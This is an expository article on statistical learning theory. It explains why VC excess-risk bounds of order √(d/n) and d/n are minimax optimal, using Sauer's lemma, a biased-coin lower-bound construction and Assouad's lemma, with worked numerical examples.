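# Minimax optimality of VC excess-risk bounds: why some distribution always makes the bound tight

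## What does a VC excess-risk bound promise?

Statistical learning theory is the study of how well a rule fitted to a limited set of examples will work on new ones. Some of its oldest results are the VC bounds, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, two Soviet mathematicians who developed the theory from the 1960s on. They concern classification with two labels, such as spam and not spam. A VC bound caps how much worse a learned classifier can be than the best classifier in a given class, whatever process generates the data. No such cap can be much lower, because for every learning method and sample size, some source of data brings this gap within a constant factor of the cap.

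A learner receives n examples drawn independently from a probability distribution it does not know. Each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its label. The learner returns a classifier, a function that assigns a label to every possible input. Any rule that turns a sample into a classifier counts as a learner, including randomised rules. The benchmark is a class H of classifiers fixed before the data are seen, such as all classifiers that split the plane with a straight line.

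The risk of a classifier h, written L(h), is the probability that h mislabels a fresh example from the same distribution. L* is the lowest risk that any classifier in the class attains, and the excess risk of a learned classifier is its risk minus L*. Excess risk therefore doesn't show whether the class was a good choice. If the best linear classifier mislabels 30% of emails, a learned linear classifier with zero excess risk also mislabels 30%. The case L* = 0 is called noiseless (or realizable). The noisy (or agnostic) case assumes nothing about the distribution, so L* may be positive, either because the labels are partly random or because no classifier in the class fits the true pattern.

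The learner cannot compute a classifier's risk because it doesn't know the distribution. It can compute the training error Lₙ(h), the fraction of its n examples that a classifier h mislabels. A classifier's risk minus its training error is its generalisation gap, which people often confuse with excess risk, though the two can differ widely. If a class has L* = 10%, a classifier with 30% training error and 31% risk has a gap of 1 percentage point and an excess risk of 21 points. Another, with no training errors and 12% risk, has a gap of 12 points and an excess risk of 2.

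The simplest learner is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks a classifier that makes the fewest training errors of any in the class. The classical upper bound applies to ERM.

### From the largest gap to the excess risk

Write ĥ for the classifier that ERM picks and h* for a best classifier in the class. The excess risk splits into three pieces:

L(ĥ) − L* = ( L(ĥ) − Lₙ(ĥ) ) + ( Lₙ(ĥ) − Lₙ(h*) ) + ( Lₙ(h*) − L(h*) ).

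The middle piece is never positive, because ERM picks the ĥ with the fewest training errors. The outer two are generalisation gaps, one with its sign reversed. If G is the largest absolute gap over all classifiers in the class, then ERM's excess risk is at most 2G, so it is enough to show that G is small with high probability. This property is called uniform convergence.

For one classifier that nobody has tuned to the sample, the problem is the same as opinion polling. Its training error is an average of n independent outcomes, each 0 or 1, whose mean is the risk. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such an average strays from its mean, gives

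P( |Lₙ(h) − L(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

With n = 1000, the gap exceeds 0.043 at most one time in twenty.

The premise fails for ERM, because its choice of classifier depends on the whole sample. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and a class of 1,024 classifiers can produce every possible labelling of ten particular inputs. Every classifier in the class has risk 1/2. If the sample consists of those ten inputs, ERM will find a classifier with no training errors, so the gap between that classifier's risk and its training error is 1/2.

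The standard repair is to ask for a small gap at every classifier simultaneously. The union bound limits the probability that at least one of several bad events happens to the sum of their probabilities. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, splits the allowed failure probability δ into |H| + 1 equal shares, one for each classifier in a finite class and one more for h*, whose training error must not come out too high. With probability at least 1 − δ, ERM's excess risk is then at most

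√( (2/n) · ln((|H| + 1)/δ) ).

For 500 classifiers, n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14. Making the class a thousand times larger, with 500,000 classifiers, raises the bound only to 0.18.

The logarithm can still become large. Sutherland considers a 100-megabyte network and counts every possible setting of its bits as a classifier. The formula then requires about 28 billion examples to guarantee an excess risk below 20 percentage points with 50% probability. The number is so large partly because the union bound counts two networks separately even when they differ by only 0.00001 in a single parameter. If a parameter can take any real value, |H| is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound.

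### Counting labellings: shattering and VC dimension

A threshold classifier on the line labels x with 1 if x ≥ a and with 0 otherwise, for some number a. There are infinitely many such classifiers, but together they produce only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ conceivable labellings of n distinct points, because the labelling changes only when a crosses one of the points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) used essentially this example in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* to introduce the growth function, the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on any n points.

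A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every labelling of them. Its VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set it shatters. The class of thresholds has d = 1. It shatters any single point, since the threshold can lie on either side of the point, but it shatters no pair, because no threshold labels the left point 1 and the right point 0.

The class of classifiers that split the plane with a straight line, where either side may be labelled 1, has VC dimension d = 3. Lines can produce all eight labellings of the corners of a triangle. Three points in a row fail, because no line separates the middle one from the outer two, but the definition requires only that some set of three points works. Any four points have a labelling that no line can produce. If they form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Otherwise, some point lies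 within the triangle or segment that the others span, and no line separates it from them. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) proves that the analogous class in k-dimensional space has VC dimension k + 1.

What makes d useful is Sauer's lemma. A class of VC dimension d produces at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d

labellings of n points, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n and the second expression applies once n ≥ d. Up to n = d the growth function may double with each new point. After that its growth is only polynomial. For d = 10 and n = 1000 the lemma allows at most about 2 × 10²⁴ labellings, against roughly 10³⁰¹ conceivable ones. Thresholds meet the limit exactly: with d = 1 the sum is n + 1.

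Sutherland's short proof rests on a stronger fact, due to Alain Pajor. On any finite set of points, a class shatters at least as many subsets (including the empty set) as it produces labellings. The argument is by induction on the number of labellings. If some classifiers disagree on a point x, we can split the class into those that label x with 1 and those that label it with 0. Each half produces fewer labellings than the whole, so by induction it shatters at least as many subsets as it has labellings. Adding the two counts of shattered subsets counts a subset T twice if both halves shatter it. But then the full class also shatters T together with x, which neither half can shatter on its own, and this extra set makes up for the double count. Since no shattered subset has more than d points, the number of labellings is at most the number of subsets of size at most d, which is Sauer's lemma.

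### The bound for an infinite class

One obstacle remains. A classifier's risk depends on its behaviour everywhere, so two classifiers that label the sample identically can have different risks, and a union bound over labellings of the sample does not control G. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got round this with a second, imaginary sample of n examples. If some classifier's training error is more than ε away from its risk, then with probability at least one half (once n ≥ 2/ε²) its error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. That comparison involves only 2n points, on which the class has finitely many labellings. Now shuffle the 2n examples at random between the two halves. For any one labelling, the chance that the error rates of the halves differ by ε/2 or more is at most 2e^(−ε²n/8). Adding up over labellings, and doubling for the first step, gives

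P( G > ε ) ≤ 4 · m(2n) · e^(−ε²n/8),

where m is the growth function. By Sauer's lemma m(2n) is polynomial in n, and the exponential beats it.

Solving for ε puts G at order √( (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ), where "order" means up to a constant factor that depends on nothing else in the problem. The constants matter in practice. With d = 10, n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the 1971 inequality limits G only to 0.73, which is no use once doubled. A later route in Sutherland's notes limits ERM's excess risk to

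√( (2d/n)(ln(n/d) + 1) ) + √( (2/n) ln(2/δ) ),

or 0.42 for the same numbers. If L* is 10%, that guarantees a risk of at most 52%, which a coin flip already achieves.

The factor ln(n/d) is an artefact of the method. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, trace it to the direct combinatorial counting in Vapnik's early bounds and say that a technique called chaining removes it. Chaining uses the similarity between classifiers. It approximates each classifier first by a member of a small finite set that disagrees with it on at most half of the inputs, then by a member of a larger set that disagrees on at most a quarter, and so on. At the k-th stage, the logarithm of the number of possible steps is of order dk. Each step changes the labels on only about a 2^(−k) share of the inputs, so the fluctuation it adds to the gap is of order √(2^(−k) · dk/n). Summed over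 all k, these terms converge to a constant times √(d/n), with no logarithm of n. The count of approximating classifiers comes from David Haussler's packing estimate. Zhang (2026) also starts from this estimate to derive a log-free bound in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning*.

Talagrand (1994), in *Sharper Bounds for Gaussian and Empirical Processes*, gave near-optimal bounds on the probability that the largest gap over a class, G, exceeds a given multiple of 1/√n. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, credit that work and a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis with settling the n^(−1/2) rate. In the modern form, found for instance in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025), G is at most a constant times √((d + ln(1/δ))/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. Doubling this bound gives the excess-risk guarantee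 for ERM in the noisy case, which is of order √(d/n) for fixed δ.

### The faster rate without noise

When L* = 0, the same sample gives a much smaller bound. The argument is simplest for a finite class, and Barik and Dey (2025) give it in lecture notes. Some classifier in the class makes no errors, so ERM's choice makes no training errors either. For a classifier with risk above ε to be chosen, it must classify all n examples correctly, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn). The union bound then limits the risk to (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n. For 500 classifiers, n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, that is 0.009, compared with 0.14 from the noisy formula. The bound is smaller because a single mistake rules a classifier out when there is no noise, whereas with noise ERM has to distinguish, say, an error rate of 30% from one of 31% using estimates that each vary by order 1/√n.

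For infinite classes, the corresponding rate is d/n, which ERM achieves only up to a logarithmic factor. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives the classical guarantee for ERM as order (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n. Removing the factor ln(n/d) requires other learners.

With d = 10 and n = 1000, √(d/n) is 0.1 and d/n is 0.01, ignoring constants. Quadrupling the data halves the first and quarters the second. Between the two cases, the rate changes smoothly with L*. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves a bound of order √(L*·d/n) + d/n for fixed δ, or about 0.04 when L* = 0.1. The constant in that bound is 7 × 10⁸, so these figures describe how error scales with n and d but don't predict the error on a particular data set.

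### For every distribution

Neither √(d/n) nor d/n depends on the data distribution. Both rates require independent examples, with fresh examples drawn from the same distribution as the training set, and the noiseless rate, d/n, also requires L* = 0. The guarantee is otherwise the same whether the inputs are pixels or blood tests, clustered or spread out. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, points out that this is attractive because the user controls the class and can easily observe n, and so can be sure that the bound applies to the problem at hand. An assumption about an unknown distribution is much harder to check.

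The bound is this general because its derivation takes the worst case at each step. Hoeffding's inequality allows for error rates near 1/2, where averages fluctuate most. The growth function is a maximum over all sets of n points, including sets that the actual data would never produce. Sutherland calls the resulting notion of learning "extremely worst-case". Massart and Nédélec call the distribution-free view "over-pessimistic", and their first piece of evidence is the jump from √(d/n) to d/n. Hanneke and Moran object that any real learning task involves a single distribution, on which the error may fall much faster than the uniform guarantee.

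The guarantee fixes n, d and δ first, then bounds the excess risk for all distributions with one number, including any that an adversary might design for exactly that n. The same bound of 0.1 applies to two well-separated clusters with clean labels and to a distribution whose labels are barely more predictable than coin flips. ERM may do far better than 0.1 on the clusters, but the bound does not reflect this because it depends only on n, d and δ.

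## What does it mean for a bound or a learner to be minimax optimal?

A single bound that holds for every distribution may still be larger than necessary. A sharper proof might lower it, or a better learner than ERM might have a smaller bound. To rule out both, we need the minimax risk, which depends on the class and the sample size but not on any particular learner.

Fix a class H and a sample size n, and write A(S) for the classifier that a learner A returns from a sample S. The learner's expected excess risk on a distribution P is its average excess risk over all the samples that P might produce, and over the learner's own coin flips if it is randomised. The minimax risk is

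M(n) = inf_A sup_P ( E[L(A(S))] − L* ).

Here sup (supremum) is the largest value over all allowed distributions, and inf (infimum) is the smallest value over all learners. If no largest or smallest value exists, each is the limit that the values approach. For a single learner, the supremum is its expected excess risk on the worst distribution for that learner. The infimum is the lowest such worst-case risk over all learners.

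A learner is minimax optimal if its worst case is within a constant factor of M(n). An upper bound is minimax optimal if the bound itself is within a constant factor of M(n). The constant must be the same for all classes and all n, and a learner whose worst case equals M(n) is exactly optimal. In the noiseless case the constants are small. Antos and Lugosi (1998), in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, put two earlier results together to show that, for every n ≥ d − 1,

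((d − 1)/(2en)) · (1 − 1/n) ≤ M(n) ≤ d/n.

With d = 10 and n = 1000, M(n) lies between 0.0017 and 0.01, so a better proof or a better learner could improve the guarantee d/n by at most a factor of six.

### A game against an adversary

Rogers (2018), in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, interprets this kind of formula as a game. A player commits to a procedure for handling n observations. An adversary, who knows the procedure and n, then picks the true state of the world to make the player's error as large as possible. In classification, the player is the learner and the adversary picks the distribution P. The adversary cannot control which n examples are drawn independently from P or foresee the learner's random choices.

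The order of moves matters because, if the adversary had to announce P first, the player could ignore the sample and return a best classifier for P, and the excess risk would be zero for every class. The adversary also knows n before choosing P, so it can pick a distribution that is hard to learn at n = 1000 but would be easy at n = 100,000.

The value of the game depends on which distributions the adversary may pick. It is of order √(d/n) if the adversary can pick any distribution, and drops to order d/n if the adversary must keep L* = 0. A claim of minimax optimality therefore has to name the set of distributions, since a learner that is optimal for one set can be suboptimal for another.

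M(n) is an average over samples, so it could in principle hide a few samples with very large excess risk. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, study the related problem of predicting a number under squared error, and distinguish learners that are optimal on average from learners that are optimal at every failure probability δ. Progressive mixture, which averages a sequence of predictors, is optimal on average but not with high probability. For classification, the lower bound reflects large excess risk on a substantial fraction of samples. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2018), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, show that once n is at least 12.8d, every learner faces some distribution on which its excess risk exceeds √(d/(320n)) with probability at least 0.238.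 For d = 10 and n = 1000, the excess risk on that distribution is more than half a percentage point in at least 23.8% of samples.

### Why an average bounds the worst case

A lower bound on M(n) must hold for every possible learner, and there are too many to find a bad distribution for each one separately. Instead, we let the adversary pick at random from a set of distributions P₁, …, P_k. A learner's worst expected excess risk is at least its average expected excess risk over the set, because a maximum is never below an average. If that average is at least b for every learner, then M(n) ≥ b. Antos and Lugosi place this trivial inequality between maximum and average "at the heart of the proof of essentially all minimax lower bounds" they know.

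Suppose there are 1000 equally likely inputs, the class contains all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them, and the learner sees a noiseless sample of n = 500. The class shatters the whole set, so d = 1000. Suppose also that a fair coin flip decides each input's label. A given input is missing from the sample with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. When it is missing, the sample gives no information about its label, so any learner gets that label wrong half the time. Every learner's error, averaged over labellings and samples, is therefore at least 30.3%, so for every learner there is a labelling on which its expected error is at least that high. We can't tell from this argument which labelling it is, and it may differ from one learner to the next.

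A learner that memorises the labels it has seen and flips a fair coin for every other input meets this bound exactly, with an error of 30.3% on each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings. The adversary cannot raise this error by making some inputs more likely than others, because in this example a uniform distribution leaves the largest share of probability unseen. The noiseless minimax risk of the class is therefore 30.3%.

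The reasoning works whenever a learner has the lowest possible average risk over a batch of distributions and the same risk on each of them. Any other learner's worst case is at least its own average, which is at least this learner's average, which equals this learner's worst case. Kontorovich and Pinelis use the same idea to find an exactly optimal learner for noisy labels when the class contains all labellings of d inputs. For each input, the learner predicts the majority label among the training examples of that input. It breaks ties by using the label that came first, and it flips a coin if the input has no training examples. Its risk is the same whichever label is more likely at each input.

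An adversary who cannot spread the inputs evenly is much weaker. Suppose ten of the 1000 inputs share 90% of the probability equally and the other 990 share the rest. A sample of 500 will almost surely contain all ten, so the unseen inputs carry only about 9.5% of the probability on average, and the coin-flipping learner errs 4.8% of the time. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) generalizes this point. The classical "no free lunch" theorem states that every learner fails on some problem when the sample is too small for the input space, and its worst case is the uniform distribution. If the distribution is known to have low Rényi entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread), the uniform distribution is ruled out and the theorem no longer applies.

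### Four claims that a bound is tight

Minimax optimality means that a bound is tight in the following sense, where c is a fixed positive constant:

for every learner and every n, there is a distribution on which the expected excess risk is at least c times the bound.

It is easy to mistake this for a stronger claim:

for every learner, there is a distribution on which the expected excess risk is at least c times the bound for infinitely many n.

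The difference is whether the adversary may change the distribution when n changes. Suppose a noiseless problem where the learner already knows every label except that of one rare input, which has probability p. If that label is a coin flip, no learner's average error is below p(1 − p)ⁿ/2. For p = 0.01, this is 0.0018 at n = 100 but only 0.0000002 at n = 1000. At n = 1000 an adversary would switch to p = 0.001, for which the error is still 0.00018. The worst-case error therefore falls tenfold, in line with 1/n, while the error for any fixed p falls exponentially.

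Devroye and Lugosi (1995) noted that the bad distributions behind their own minimax bounds vary with n in this way. Antos and Lugosi then asked when a single distribution is enough. A single distribution is never enough for a finite class in the noiseless case, however large its VC dimension, because ERM's error falls exponentially on each distribution. For many geometric classes, including half-spaces (the inputs on one side of a flat boundary) and balls, one distribution keeps the error above a constant times k/n for infinitely many n, where k is the number of parameters. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) gave the general answer in *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves*. They define a new dimension, never larger than d, and show that it replaces d in the best lower bound of this kind.

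These stronger lower bounds are also harder to prove. Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization*, explain why for a seller who sets a price after seeing a sample of what buyers would pay. A distribution-free lower bound can use a different hard distribution for each n. But the usual constructions involve buyers with only two possible valuations, and on any one such distribution the seller's loss shrinks exponentially as n grows.

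"Tight" could also mean that the bound is close to the true excess risk on every distribution. The VC bound is not tight in this sense, since ERM's excess risk may be far below the bound when the data form well-separated clusters with clean labels. Bounds that depend on more than n and d can come closer, but *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves limits on them for overparameterised models, which are flexible enough to fit their training set under many labellings.

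Practitioners usually want to know whether the bound is close to the error on the data at hand. A minimax theorem doesn't answer this, because the question concerns one distribution and one n. An experiment on one data source can't test the theorem either. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) explains that observing the minimax rate would require measuring the learner's error on many distributions and keeping only the worst result at each n. A VC bound can therefore be minimax optimal even when the test error is far below it.

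### Every class, or only some

Lower bounds also differ in which classes they cover. The VC lower bounds hold for every class of VC dimension d, apart from a few trivial exceptions. Any such class shatters some set of d inputs, and the adversary can put all the probability on that set. The class contains every labelling of those inputs, so it is at least as hard to learn as the class of all labellings of d points. Choosing a different class with the same d therefore doesn't improve the rate.

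The choice of class can still change the constant. Kontorovich and Pinelis define one constant for the hardest class of VC dimension d and another for the easiest, which is the class of all labellings of d points. In the noisy case, the minimax risk of the easiest class approaches 0.17·√(d/n) as n/d grows, which is about 0.017 for d = 10 and n = 1000. The constant for the hardest class is finite, but they think current methods can't calculate it exactly.

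Other lower bounds show only that some class of a given size is hard. In the problem that Høgsgaard and colleagues study, the adversary picks both the distribution and the set of M functions that the learner competes with. The resulting minimax rate is of order ln(M)/n, but a particular set of M functions may be much easier. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) uses both kinds of result in one proof. It starts with the ordinary noiseless lower bound, which holds for any class with at least three classifiers. For proper learners, whose output must belong to the class, it adds a stronger bound that holds only for a specially built class of each VC dimension. According to *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021), proper learners can avoid an extra factor of ln(n) in their error for some classes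 but not others, depending on properties of the class that the VC dimension does not capture.

The VC dimension alone can also fail to determine the minimax risk when the adversary must choose from a smaller set of distributions. Massart and Nédélec consider distributions on which every label is more predictable than a coin flip by at least a fixed margin. Provided that some noise remains, the minimax risk then contains a logarithmic factor in n for half-spaces in two or more dimensions, but not for some other classes of finite VC dimension.

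The trivial exceptions arise in the noiseless case, where *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) assumes that the class has at least three classifiers. With only one classifier, there is nothing to learn. A class made up of a classifier and its opposite has d = 1, but a single clean example reveals which of the two is correct, so the error is then zero rather than of order 1/n. Any class with three or more classifiers contains two that agree on some input and disagree on another, so the adversary can put nearly all the probability on the input where they agree and make the other one rare. With label noise, one example is no longer enough to identify the correct classifier in a pair of opposites, and the lower bound of order √(d/n) applies to every class with d ≥ 1.

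### Optimality does not rank learners on a given task

We can compare two learners on the earlier example of 1000 equally likely inputs and a sample of 500, this time with a true label that is either 1 everywhere or 0 everywhere. The first is the coin-flipping learner. The second memorises the labels it has seen and answers 1 for every other input.

| Learner | Error if all labels are 1 | Error if all labels are 0 | Worst case over all labellings |
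|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1 on unseen inputs | 0% | 61% | 61% |
| Flips a coin on unseen inputs | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Both learners are forms of ERM, because they make no training errors and the class contains every labelling. Their average errors over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings are equal, at 30.3%, because the learner that answers 1 does better on labellings with many 1s and correspondingly worse on those with many 0s. The coin flipper has half the worst-case error, because it treats the two labels alike and so no labelling is harder for it than any other. But on a task where every label is 1, its error is 30 percentage points higher. A learner that gives unseen inputs the most common training label would make no errors when all the labels are the same, whether 0 or 1.

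Dughmi and Pour (*Relatively Smart*, 2026) describe a class for which such a majority rule does very well or very badly depending on the distribution. Each classifier in the class gives the same label to all but at most √N of the N inputs, so with N = 10,000 there are at most 100 exceptions. If the inputs are equally likely, a learner that always predicts the most common training label errs less than 2% of the time after one example. Yet the class has VC dimension 201, and an adversary who spreads the probability evenly over 201 shattered inputs can make any learner err almost half the time after one example. If half of the probability falls on the exceptions, the majority learner errs half the time no matter how many examples it gets.

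The minimax criterion and performance on fixed distributions sometimes favour different learners. For predictions under squared error, Høgsgaard and colleagues report that ERM over M functions has worst-case excess risk of order √(ln(M)/n), while the optimum is ln(M)/n. But on any fixed distribution, ERM selects a best function except with exponentially small probability. Progressive mixture is minimax optimal on average but cannot match that exponential rate. Q-aggregation achieves both minimax optimality and the exponential rate for finite sets of functions. Høgsgaard and colleagues also prove that no learner can achieve both for some infinite sets.

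When the VC dimension is infinite, the minimax criterion can favour a useless learner. Antos and Lugosi consider the class of all finite sets of real numbers, where a classifier labels the members of its set 1 and everything else 0. In the noiseless case, the adversary can spread the probability over so many points that the sample is almost useless, so the minimax risk is 50% for every sample size n. A learner that ignores its data and flips a coin for each input is therefore minimax optimal. Antos and Lugosi's learner predicts 1 only for inputs it has already seen labelled 1. Its worst-case error is close to 100%, but on every fixed distribution its error falls to zero exponentially fast as n grows.

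## Which distribution makes the bound tight when labels are noisy?

With noisy labels, the adversary can make one label slightly more common than the other at each of d points, and the learner has to find out which. If the bias toward that label is of order √(d/n), n examples are too few to identify it reliably at every point, and the wrong guesses add up to an excess risk of order √(d/n). Devroye and Lugosi used a version of this construction in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (1995). They credit Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and also Hans Ulrich Simon, with earlier lower bounds of the same order.

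### Biased coins on a shattered set

Let H be a class of VC dimension d, and let x₁, …, x_d be points that it shatters. The adversary gives each of these points probability 1/d. At each xᵢ, the favoured label sᵢ appears with probability (1 + β)/2 and the other label with probability (1 − β)/2, where the bias β is between 0 and 1. There are 2^d ways to choose the favoured labels, which gives a family of 2^d distributions that differ only in these labels.

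The best possible classifier predicts the favoured label at every point. H contains such a classifier because it shatters the points, so L* = (1 − β)/2. A classifier that predicts the other label at xᵢ errs there with probability (1 + β)/2 instead of (1 − β)/2. That is an increase of β at a point with probability 1/d, so for any classifier h

L(h) − L* = (β/d) · (number of points where h does not predict the favoured label).

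A learner's expected excess risk is therefore the average, over the d points, of β times its chance of picking the wrong label there.

With d = 10 and n = 1000, the worst bias is β = 0.0752, so the labels at each point split about 53.8 to 46.2. The best classifier errs 46.2% of the time, and a coin flip errs 50% of the time. Each point receives about 100 examples. The favoured label leads by 7.5 examples on average, but the lead has a standard deviation of about 10, so the wrong label is often ahead. A learner that follows the majority at each point picks the wrong label at about 2.3 of the 10 points. Its risk is about 47.9%, so its excess risk is about 0.017.

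### Why no learner beats the majority vote

Suppose the adversary chooses the favoured labels by d independent fair coin flips. A learner's worst-case excess risk is at least its average over the 2^d possible distributions, so it is enough to show that this average is high for every learner.

Only the labels that the learner has seen at xᵢ can help it guess sᵢ. The positions of the examples don't help, because their distribution doesn't depend on the favoured labels. The labels at another point xⱼ don't help either, because they depend only on sⱼ, which the adversary chose independently of sᵢ. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2018), in *A New Lower Bound for Agnostic Learning with Sample Compression Schemes*, call the labels at xᵢ a sufficient statistic. This means that for any rule that uses the whole sample to guess sᵢ, there is a rule, possibly randomised, that uses only the labels at xᵢ and errs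 equally often.

In real data, labels at other inputs usually help predict the label at a new one. If nine similar emails are spam, the tenth probably is too. The adversary's coin flips remove all such patterns, and knowing the class doesn't help either, because it contains every labelling of the points.

Now suppose that label 1 has appeared a times at xᵢ and label 0 has appeared b times. If 1 is the favoured label, these observations have probability proportional to (1 + β)^a (1 − β)^b. If 0 is the favoured label, the exponents swap. The ratio of the two probabilities is

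((1 + β)/(1 − β))^(a − b),

which is above 1 exactly when a > b. Both possibilities were equally likely at the start, so the best guess is the majority label, and when there is a tie any guess is as good as any other.

Write e_k(β) for the probability that a majority vote among k labels picks the wrong one, with a coin flip to break ties. The number of examples N that land on a given point is random, with mean n/d. For every learner, the average excess risk over the 2^d distributions is then at least

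β · E[e_N(β)],

and majority vote achieves exactly this value. On these points majority vote is a form of ERM, because a classifier that follows the majority at each point makes the fewest training errors. Its excess risk is the same on all 2^d distributions.

An improper learner has no advantage here, because even if it returns a classifier outside H, that classifier agrees with some member of H on the d points that matter. Randomisation doesn't help either. Once the learner's coin flips are fixed, its rule is deterministic and does no better than majority vote on average, so a mixture of such rules does no better. The argument holds even if the learner is given the d points, their probabilities and β, as long as it isn't given the favoured labels. *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks* (2026) follows the same steps for networks that activate only part of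 their units on each input. It fixes a family of distributions before sampling and then averages over it for an arbitrary learning rule, "including an improper or randomized one".

### A lower bound with explicit constants

To finish the proof we need to show that majority votes go wrong often enough. Let V be the lead of the favoured label among k labels, that is, its count minus the count of the other label, and let

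r_k(β) = P(V > 0) − P(V < 0).

Since a tie leads to an error half the time, e_k(β) = (1 − r_k(β))/2. An upper bound on r_k therefore gives a lower bound on the chance of error.

When β is small, any particular sequence of k labels with lead v has probability close to (1 + βv)/2^k. If we add up these probabilities, counting sequences with a positive lead as positive and those with a negative lead as negative, we find that r_k(β) starts out as β times the average of |V| for fair coins. Kontorovich and Pinelis show that r_k is a concave function of β, so it never rises above this initial straight line. For fair coins the average of V² is k, so the average of |V| is at most √k. Hence r_k(β) ≤ β√k, and

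e_k(β) ≥ (1 − β√k)/2.

The average of √N is at most √(n/d), because the square root is concave. Every learner's average excess risk is therefore at least

(β/2) · (1 − β√(n/d)).

Setting β = ½√(d/n), which requires n ≥ d/4 so that β is at most 1, gives

M(n) ≥ (1/8) · √(d/n).

This proves that ERM's guarantee of order √(d/n) has the best possible order for every class with d ≥ 1. For d = 10 and n = 1000, the lower bound is 0.0125. Audibert reached the same constant by a different method in *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation*. Kontorovich and Pinelis extend the range to n ≥ 3d/41.

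### Choosing the bias

The factor 1/8 comes from the straight-line estimate. With many examples per point, we can instead use the central limit theorem, which says that the lead V is roughly normal, here with mean kβ and variance close to k. A majority vote then goes wrong with probability about Φ(−β√k), where Φ is the normal distribution function: Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Set β = z√(d/n) and k = n/d. The excess risk of majority vote is about

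z · Φ(−z) · √(d/n).

The product zΦ(−z) reaches its maximum of 0.170 at z ≈ 0.752, where Φ(−z) ≈ 0.226. The table gives the resulting figures for d = 10 and n = 1000.

| Bias β | Split of the labels at each point | Chance that the majority is wrong | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 51.3 to 48.7 | 40% | 0.010 |
| 0.075 | 53.8 to 46.2 | 23% | 0.017 |
| 0.15 | 57.5 to 42.5 | 7% | 0.010 |
| 0.30 | 65 to 35 | 0.1% | under 0.001 |

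Smaller biases are easier for the learner because each mistake adds little error. At β = 0.025 the learner gets four in ten points wrong, but each wrong label adds only 2.5 percentage points to the error at that point. Larger biases are also easier, because the chance of a wrong majority falls much faster than the error from each mistake rises. At β = 0.30 a mistake adds twelve times as much error, but the favoured label leads by about 30 votes in 100, so the majority is almost never wrong.

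Massart and Nédélec find the same threshold. The margin in their noise condition corresponds to β here, and their lower bound begins to differ from the general √(d/n) bound once the margin reaches √(d/n), which is 0.1 in our example. The hardest bias is a little below 0.1.

The peak is broad, so the adversary doesn't need to choose the best β exactly. Any β between 0.05 and 0.10 gives an excess risk of at least 0.015. But β must shrink as n grows, because any fixed bias eventually becomes easy to detect.

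### Assouad's lemma

We could work out the best reply exactly for biased coins, but this is too hard in most problems. A lemma that Patrice Assouad published in 1983 gives a lower bound without requiring the best reply. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) states the lemma for a family of 2^d distributions, one for each string of d bits, and a loss that counts the bits a rule gets wrong.

The lemma uses the total variation distance (TV) between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if a single observation always tells them apart. Call two strings neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit. For every rule that guesses the string from the data, there is some string for which the expected number of wrong bits is at least

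(d/2) · (1 − t),

where t is the largest total variation distance between the data distributions of two neighbours.

*Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) includes a short proof of the lemma. The proof fixes one bit and pairs each string with the neighbour that differs from it only in that bit. The probability that a rule guesses 1 for this bit differs by at most the TV between the two members of a pair. The rule's two error probabilities therefore add up to at least 1 − TV, so it gets the bit wrong with probability at least (1 − TV)/2, averaged over the pair. Averaging over all pairs and summing over the d bits gives the lemma. The paper then applies the lemma to algorithms that minimise a function using only measurements of its values. It converts each coordinate of the algorithm's output to a sign, and the lemma shows that at least three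 eighths of these signs are wrong on average.

To bound excess risk, we can use the version of the lemma in *Geometry, Computation, and Optimality in Stochastic Optimization* (2019), where a mistake in bit j adds at least δⱼ to the excess risk. The minimax risk is then at least half the sum of δⱼ(1 − TVⱼ), where TVⱼ compares the data when bit j is 1 with the data when it is 0, averaged over the other bits. For biased coins, each δⱼ is β/d, and TVⱼ is the average of r_N(β) because the samples differ only in the N labels at one point. Substituting these values gives β · E[e_N(β)] again, so using the lemma doesn't weaken the bound here.

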